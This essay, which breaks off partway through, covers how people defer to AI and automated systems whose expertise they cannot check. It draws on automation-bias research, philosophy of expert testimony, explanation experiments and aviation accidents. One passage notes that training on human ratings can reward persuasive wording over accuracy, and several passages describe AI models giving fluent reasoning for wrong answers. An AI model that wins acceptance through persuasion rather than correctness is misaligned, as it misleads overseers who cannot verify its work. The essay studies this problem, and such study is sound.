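# Humans who cannot check a machine's expertise: deference to automated systems in specialised technical domains

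## What it means to be unable to check a machine

Many people supervise automated systems without the knowledge to tell whether a given output is right. Patients read medical advice from chatbots, judges read computed risk scores, and managers sign off on software they could not have written. Early research on the subject was in aviation, where psychologists working with NASA were studying how pilots respond to faulty electronic advice by the early 1990s. The subject has grown since then because AI models now answer questions in medicine, mathematics and engineering at a level few of their users can match. An operator is the person who receives a system's output and may accept, reject or act on it. Domain expertise is the knowledge an operator needs to judge an output in a particular field on its merits.

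An operator with no training in physics asks an AI model which of four energy differences would allow an instrument to tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model correctly answers 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. It explains that a short-lived state has a blurred energy, that the blur here is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and that only one of the four options is larger than that. The question comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and appears in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page that ranks AI models on the set. Suppose the model had instead answered 10⁻⁸ electronvolts and explained, just as fluently, that the gap has to match the longer of the two lifetimes. A physicist would reject this at once, but the operator would see a number and a paragraph of reasons in both cases, and neither would look wrong.

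An operator who is unable to check a machine cannot, without help, verify its output, which means establishing that the output is correct by some means other than trusting its source. The operator can still defer, which means accepting the output because the machine produced it, without judging its merits.

### Knowledge, time and access

A person may be unable to check a machine because they lack the knowledge, the time, or access to the evidence. Lack of time or access can prevent even a fully qualified person from checking.

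Time pressure can make people less able to check a machine. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes an experiment in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. When it conflicted, the pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were right less often.

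An operator's access to the data needed to check a machine depends on the machine's design. Mosier writes that cockpit displays often omit the data a pilot would need to retrace what the automation is doing, or make it hard to find. One of her examples is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight control unit was in another mode, in which the setting "–33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. Any airline pilot knows the difference between an angle and a rate of descent, but the two set-ups looked very much alike on the panel.

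More time would have helped the pilots in the experiment, and a clearer display might have saved the crew near Strasbourg, because these people knew how to use the information once they had it. The operator with the physics question lacks that knowledge, so an afternoon to think and a full record of the model's calculation would help little. This lack of knowledge is the obstacle that matters here, although in practice it is often combined with too little time or unclear information.

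Being unable to check a machine is also common. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI outputs in bulk, accepts that crowds of ordinary people can label simple images.

According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, the same crowds fail to judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Experts face limits too, because people specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the prospect of AI solutions too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any single person to verify in full. For example, a cardiologist reading an output that also depends on kidney function and drug chemistry may be qualified to check only a third of it.

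Knowledge also comes in degrees, and an explanation can help a reader check part of an answer. Another sample question on the Vals AI page describes a cancer that a recessive gene causes in 1 in 400 people, and asks what share of the population carries the gene without being at risk. The worked answer takes the square root of 1/400 to get a gene frequency of 1/20, then multiplies 2 × 19/20 × 1/20 to get 38/400. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that arithmetic, but readers have to trust that the formula is right for the population in question unless they know some genetics.

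### Automation bias

Most of the classic research on people who accept wrong outputs concerns operators who could have detected the error. Its central concept is automation bias, which means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, despite available evidence against it. Acting on a wrong cue is an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no cue is an error of omission.

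The best-known demonstration is a simulated engine fire in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared crews using electronic checklists with crews using paper ones. In the scenario, which Mosier later described in a book chapter, a twin-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the runway. The fire light for the left engine comes on briefly and goes out, an "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and an electronic checklist for shutting down that engine opens by itself. On the centre panel, the left engine's readings dip and then recover. The right engine is deteriorating fast, but the electronic aids don't show this. A pilot who follows the checklist therefore shuts down the healthier engine and has to return on the worse one.

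*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study, reports that 75% of pilots using an automated checklist in a simulator shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. It describes the engine as one that was not on fire, which makes the checklist sound more absurd than it was. According to Mosier, there had been a real but brief fire warning, and the mistake was to ignore the gauges, which every pilot could read and which showed which engine was in worse shape.

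A larger experiment, reported in Skitka's *Automation* for NASA, measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, tracking a target, watching four gauges and following their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

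Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Automation bias is hard to eliminate partly because an aid that causes it can still improve overall performance.

### Saving effort or trusting too much

Researchers have offered two explanations for why people defer to automated systems. In what Jovchevski and colleagues call the cognitive-heuristic account, people use the automated cue as a shortcut because looking at everything else takes effort. In what they call the overtrust account, people trust the system more than its record warrants.

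Skitka's students fit the first explanation better. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% on average when it was 94%. They still followed it, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

Other experiments point to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes then raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Giving people more information may therefore fail to reduce overtrust.

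The two explanations may apply in different conditions. In early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were easy to see, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. In later work, where the evidence took more effort to find, the link was weak. Pilots can also misremember the evidence. Mosier reports that pilots in later engine-fire simulations "remembered" several indications that had confirmed the fire and justified the shutdown, though none had been present. Pilots' reports that they checked are therefore poor evidence that they did.

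Jovchevski and colleagues build on these two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine's cue without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator has taken in the contrary evidence and still follows the cue. They regard the weak form as close to negligence. The strong form is a kind of deference, since the operator gives the machine's judgment more authority than their own.

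A sceptic can doubt that the strong form exists and reply that such people are merely unsure of themselves and sensibly side with a system that has served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that overtrust depends on how reliable the system actually is, whatever the operator's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but follows the scoring system's high-risk label, despite knowing that the system learned from data with too few gig workers like this applicant. That seems a fair case of bias, because the officer knows of a specific flaw that bears on this applicant. Without such knowledge, a wrong outcome is weak evidence of bias, since even someone who trusts a 94% reliable system exactly as much as it deserves will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

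Their most direct evidence is a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate when they had no advice, compared with 44% when they were advised to cooperate and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. In clinical experiments, doctors have given up correct judgments in a similar way, and critics have accused the US Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 of automation bias.

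### When there is no evidence the operator can read

Both forms of automation bias require accessible evidence that the operator neglected or overruled. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction, for example, shows automation bias only if the instruments visibly contradict it. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this requirement as part of the concept. For them, evidence that exists somewhere in the system is accessible only if the operator could recognise the contradiction with full effort and "given role-appropriate expertise".

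An operator who cannot read the evidence may therefore defer to a machine, and be wrong, without being biased. For example, a patient may have blood results that contradict a chatbot's advice but be unable to interpret them. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify.

The phrase "role-appropriate" leaves open the harder case of a person who lacks the knowledge their role requires. Suppose a hospital assigns an administrator with no medical training to approve AI diagnoses. The evidence is accessible by the standard of the role, which calls for a doctor's knowledge, but the administrator cannot assess it however hard they try. Calling their errors automation bias would wrongly blame the administrator, when the fault lies mainly with whoever made the appointment.

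This limits what warnings can do. Warning people about automation bias in effect means asking them to look at the other evidence before they act. That is sound advice for a pilot, although Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The patient with the blood results cannot check other evidence. A patient who heeds the warning can only trust the system less overall, and will then reject good advice along with bad. Researchers call rejecting good advice under-reliance and accepting bad advice over-reliance.

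### How wide the gap can be

GPQA, a test for AI models that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, gives a rough measure of the gap between people with domain expertise and people without it. To build it, specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. With four options, blind guessing would give 25%.

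The non-experts tried hard, spending over 35 minutes on the average question, with large bonuses for correct answers. One sample question suggests why the web helped them so little. A chemist leaves the laboratory complaining that "my compounds are on top of each other", and the reader has to say what this means. The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, so they travel the same distance in chromatography, a method for separating mixtures. A non-expert who searches for the phrase has no particular reason to choose that answer over another option, that the compounds are sticking to each other.

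Artificial Analysis attributes these figures to GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions, but they cannot be correct for that selection. Vals AI explains that a question entered Diamond only if the experts answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, so non-experts cannot have scored above 33.3% on it. The experts' 65% comes from the whole collection before any filtering. It understates what they knew, because some questions were faulty and some wrong answers were slips that the experts themselves acknowledged. Leaving out those slips raises their score to 74%.

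AI models have since passed both groups. The best score that Artificial Analysis lists for Diamond is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish between them. A non-expert who consulted such a model on these questions would see about four wrong answers in every hundred and would have to identify them. GPQA does not measure how well people do that, because its non-experts had to find the answers themselves. Judging an answer that comes with reasoning could be easier, since there are steps to examine, or harder, if the reasoning is persuasive and wrong.

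## How people judge an expert they cannot check

People relied on experts they could not check long before they relied on machines, and philosophers have asked whether such reliance is rational. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them in one lifetime.

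### Why deferring to an expert can be rational

Hardwig's solution is that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's evidence is that the expert has done the research the claim requires. Hardwig argues that this is enough even if the layperson could never learn to do that research and would not understand its results. He believed in relativity, for example, although he couldn't follow the mathematics.

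Hardwig's main argument is that rejecting deference to experts leads to an absurd conclusion. The members of a complex society know far more between them than any one of them can learn, so if it were irrational to take beliefs from experts, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

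Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections, but only an expert can tell whether an objection is any good. He even advises patients who get conflicting medical opinions against reading up on their problem and then diagnosing themselves. He admits that false experts will sometimes fool a careful layperson. Where the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople must either suspend judgment or choose on a basis that isn't rational.

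Hardwig's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a machine. His layperson trusts a doctor because the doctor has trained and examined the patient, and most people know roughly what that involves. Few operators have a comparable idea of how an AI model arrives at a diagnosis, so they need other reasons to think its output is probably right.

### Goldman's question

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disliked Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind", and asked how a novice could justifiably choose between two human experts who contradict each other. The novice can't use their own opinions about the subject. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

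Goldman lists five sources of evidence that novices might use to judge experts: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He is only moderately hopeful about them. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees with him that novices do badly when they try to settle the disputed issue themselves, but doubts that his approach reliably gives them better justified judgments. All five sources have counterparts for machines, but most of these are weaker evidence.

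### Agreement

An operator who doubts one AI model can put the same question to another. Whether their agreement is evidence that the answer is right depends on how the second model reached it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

He shows this with a formula from probability theory. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert endorsing it. The weight of their joint endorsement is

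P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first expert's word, and the second is what the second expert adds. A blind follower endorses whatever the first expert endorses, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they follow as often when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. The second opinion counts only if the person giving it would sometimes have avoided the first expert's mistakes.

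Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the first model endorses the claim, the claim is 90% likely to be true. If the second model agrees and the two make their mistakes independently, the figure rises to almost 99%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 90%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, the figure is about 93%, which is closer to the figure for one model than to the figure for two independent models.

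Two models can share mistakes because their developers trained them on much of the same text, or trained one on the other's output. Goldman notes a similar problem with human experts, since people in one field often learned from the same teachers. But a novice can at least ask where two doctors trained, while operators seldom know what a model was trained on.

One machine can also copy another's mistake directly. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models computer code to search for security flaws, along with notes from a conventional program-analysis tool. They falsified some of the notes. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the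 models often looked for the check and found it.

If the tool and the model agree that some code is safe, the operator may have little evidence beyond the tool's claim. Their agreement that code is unsafe is stronger evidence, because the models examined such claims more critically. Liu and Gao also had a model verify each note in a separate step before the audit. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

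### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, since established experts award them to newcomers who have mastered what those experts consider basic. The nearest counterparts for a machine are benchmark scores, reviews by specialists and approval by regulators. These are easy to use because, for example, people who can't understand a set of graduate-level science questions can still understand that a model got 96% of them right.

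Such scores are harder to generalise from than a medical licence. A licensed doctor has spent years in supervised practice, and human skills tend to occur together, so patients can reasonably expect competence in cases the exam didn't cover. A model that does well on an exam may lack abilities that every doctor who passes it has. Developers can also replace a model while keeping the product's name, so that the old score no longer applies to the system people are using.

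A model may also have seen the test questions during its training, and researchers can look for signs of this. Before the diagnosis experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, truncated descriptions of 20 patient cases and asked it to continue them. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, which suggests that the model had not memorised the cases. A hospital manager choosing a product is unlikely to run such a test and has to trust whoever did. Hardwig makes the same point about asking one doctor to recommend another, which extends a layperson's dependence on experts without ending it.

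An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Hardwig argues that an expert's bias matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can detect it by testing the expert's arguments.

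The company that sells a machine has a fee and a reputation to protect, even though the machine does not. The company often chooses which test results to publish and earns more if customers trust the product, which is a good reason to prefer evaluations by outsiders. Knowing the seller's interest gives little help in choosing between two commercial products, because both sellers have the same one. It also doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. These ratings can reward persuasive wording as well as accuracy, and a reader without domain expertise will struggle to tell the two apart.

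### Track record

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use them, he argues, because some claims that only an expert can judge at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could have known whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, car owners who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the repair. A novice can infer that someone who keeps getting such things right knows something, provided that lucky guesses are unlikely.

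Machines are easier to test than human experts. A tester can run a machine on hundreds of past cases with known outcomes in an afternoon, which no human expert would agree to, but a clean record on those cases proves less than people might expect.

Suppose a system makes errors at a rate p across independent trials. The probability of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which the run had a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

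| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in 10,000 further cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But 300 cases without an error can't rule out a rate of 1%, which might be acceptable in a tool that sorts letters but alarming in one that sets drug doses. A single error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

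The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If operators notice only half of a system's errors, the bound after 300 cases without a noticed error is 2%. If they would notice none of the errors, they cannot infer the error rate from a clean log of any length.

Many operators are close to that position because they learn outcomes late or never. A prediction of someone's ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years to test. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended on release. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even a known outcome may reveal little, since many patients recover after the wrong treatment and a badly designed beam may never carry its full load. Goldman's example is a juror, who cannot look up the expert witnesses' track records.

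A good record may also come from cases unlike the next one. The loan officer imagined by Jovchevski and colleagues had this problem because the scoring system had learned from too few gig workers. Even a long record can contain few relevant cases. If a rare disease accounts for 1% of a clinic's patients, 300 cases without an error will include about three people who have it. Three correct diagnoses are compatible, at the same 95% level, with an error rate of up to 63% for that disease. A new version of the software raises a similar doubt about the whole record.

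### Explanations

An operator who has no useful track record for an AI model can still consider the explanation that such models give with most answers. These explanations correspond to the arguments on Goldman's list. Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an expert's argument can justify belief. The justification is direct when the listener can judge the premises and how well they support the conclusion. Novices can rarely do this, because much of an expert's argument consists of statements that only people in the field can assess.

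Novices who cannot judge an argument directly can sometimes still use it as a sign of which expert knows more. If one expert answers every point and the other has no reply, the first is probably better informed. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs, because debaters and witnesses can practise them. AI models produce smooth reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, and usually no opponent challenges those reasons. Some researchers have tried to supply an opponent by staging debates.

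Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors have given mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies and found contradictory results for nearly every kind of explanation. They blame this partly on researchers who describe their tasks poorly and test too little with the systems' intended users. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings as conflicting.

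Earlier experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) help explain the conflict. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. On smaller mazes, which people could solve quite easily themselves, the route made no clear difference.

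The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer, instead of one cent, also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. An explanation reduces over-reliance if checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

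But the researchers chose mazes because mazes require no domain knowledge, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. A layperson reading a physics explanation can't recognise the equivalent mistake, whatever the reward for finding it. The result therefore applies best to people who could check the output but might not bother.

Radiologists can check a good deal for themselves, and Spitzer and colleagues tested 101 of them on 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with little or no explanation.

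Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists using the reasoning to spot the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice offer little support for this explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw little or no explanation followed between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether any explanation they saw was correct. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first choice at least 63% of the time when that choice was wrong.

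Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with it and in 15 with the standard output. On cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant gain. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, so the format itself may have helped, but it does not seem to have made these experts better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than a bare answer did.

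The closest test of how people judge answers they cannot check is an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

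| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a case for it, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Both kinds of explanation led people to accept more right answers, but neither helped them reject wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that explanations increased this share, which they call "false trust". Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

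Explanations helped a little overall. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they correctly judged whether an answer was right 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% of the time with the model's reasoning, where chance would be 50%. Whether participants felt helped was a poor indicator of whether they judged correctly. When they found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

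Goldman's formula for a second expert suggests that an explanation is evidence for an answer only to the extent that it would have looked worse had the answer been wrong. To someone who can't follow the subject, the explanation for a wrong answer often looks just as good. In the experiment, half of all the answers were right, compared with 57.9% of those that people accepted after reading the model's reasoning, which is a small gain for the effort of reading it. Such readers do better to base their trust mainly on how the system has performed in tests on similar cases, if they can find the results.

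People can still check the parts of an answer that fall within their own knowledge, like the arithmetic in the genetics question. If a chatbot recommends a drug on the assumption that the patient has no allergies, and the patient has one, that is a good reason to reject the advice or ask a doctor. Finding no such mistake is only a weak reason to accept the advice.

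## When following the machine is the better policy

An operator who doubts a machine's output can override it. Overrides correct some of the machine's errors, but they also replace some correct outputs with wrong ones. Human review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it adds.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a machine is right with probability p. An operator reviews every output and rejects a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. The operator's replacement for a rejected wrong output is right with probability r, while any replacement for a right output is wrong.

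Right outputs that the operator accepts make up p(1 − f) of the total. Wrong outputs that the operator rejects and replaces correctly make up (1 − p)dr. Accuracy after review is therefore

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr

Without review, accuracy is p. Review helps only if the first figure is larger than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − p)dr > pf

The left side is the share of errors that the operator corrects, and the right side is the share that the operator adds.

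In an invented example, a machine is right 95% of the time. A non-expert rejects 30% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones, and finds the correct replacement half the time. An expert rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones, and finds the correct replacement 80% of the time. Compared with always following the machine, the non-expert's rejections lower accuracy and the expert's raise it.

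| Per 10,000 outputs, of which 9,500 are right | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 475 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 150 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 75 | 240 |
| Right outputs after review | 9,100 | 9,645 |

The non-expert lowers accuracy from 95% to 91%, while the expert raises it to about 96.5%. The non-expert has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, since they are six times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. But there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so most of their rejections are mistakes.

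Rearranging the condition gives the machine accuracy above which a given reviewer does harm. Review helps only if dr/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For the non-expert, dr/f is 3, so their review helps only if the machine is right less than 75% of the time. For the expert, dr/f is 48, which raises the limit to about 98%. If the machine improved to 99%, the expert's review would make the results slightly worse.

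Real non-experts can do worse than the one in the invented example. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues with engineering exam problems, people who saw the model's reasoning rejected 46% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the correct one, their reviewing would improve accuracy only if the machine was right less than about 65% of the time. But half the answers in that experiment were wrong, and people reviewing a better machine might reject fewer answers.

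The result also changes if the operator can refer doubtful outputs to a specialist instead of replacing them. If the non-expert in the table refers all 625 outputs they would have rejected, and the specialist gets 95% of those cases right, accuracy rises to about 96.2%, although the specialist looks at only one output in 16. The non-expert's doubts are useful here because the specialist now supplies the answer.

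### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Let M be the cost of a machine error that nobody corrects, and R the cost of rejecting a right output. Review then lowers the expected cost if

(1 − p)drM > pfR

For the non-expert in the example, this holds if M is more than about 6.3 times R. If a needless rejection leads to a repeat blood test and an uncorrected error leads to a week in hospital, the non-expert's review may be worth having even though it makes the system less accurate.

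Rare catastrophes can have the same effect. Suppose that 490 of the machine's 500 errors cause one unit of harm each and the other ten cause 1,000 units each, for a total of 10,490. The non-expert corrects 15% of them and adds 475 new errors that cause one unit each, which brings the total to about 9,390, roughly 10% less than without review.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that in radiology and bail decisions, it can be worth including people even where AI is more accurate on average, if the people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors.

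High stakes justify human review only if the reviewer catches disastrous errors and seldom causes them. If the non-expert in the example catches none of the ten catastrophic errors, the total rises to about 10,890 units, which is higher than without review. Two catastrophes among the 475 errors that the non-expert adds would also make review worse than no review. Some disastrous errors are easy to catch, such as a prescription for a hundred tablets a day, but others look ordinary to someone outside the field.

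### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues studied when people and AI together do better than either alone. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

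On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study, both run with the same set-up, illustrate the difference. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Since a review is either fake or genuine, participants must have overturned four more right verdicts than wrong ones per hundred reviews. In the other task, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures.

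Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the formula, because skill should raise d and r and lower f. A person who is worse than the machine overall could still recognise a particular kind of error it makes, but the averages suggest that people rarely caught enough of these errors to make up for the right answers they rejected.

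The averages warrant caution because results varied widely between experiments, and about 85% of the measurements came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing, people and machines together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also point out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

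Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone assumes that someone knows which one is better. An organisation that has never tested its staff and its AI separately doesn't know this, and could lose far more by choosing the wrong one than by combining them.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the result could easily be due to chance.

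### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, a computed risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

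Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result met the trial's criterion that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI lowered the rate.

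The trial by Gommers and colleagues compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and it provides good evidence that adding AI improved the experts' screening. No group had AI read the mammograms alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment or made it worse. It offers even less support for the claim that someone who isn't a radiologist would improve on the AI.

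### The Überlingen collision

In one situation, aviation authorities require pilots to follow a machine even when a human expert tells them to do the opposite. The rule came after a collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet.

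Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks other aircraft through signals from their transponders. If it predicts a collision, it first alerts the crew to the traffic and then issues an advisory to climb or descend. The two units coordinate their advisories, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, a controller in Zurich was alone at two workstations, handling the Tupolev, the Boeing and a late arrival at a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his direct telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Just as he finished speaking, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend".

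The Boeing's captain began to descend within seconds. The Tupolev was already starting to descend. Its copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and wrongly told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

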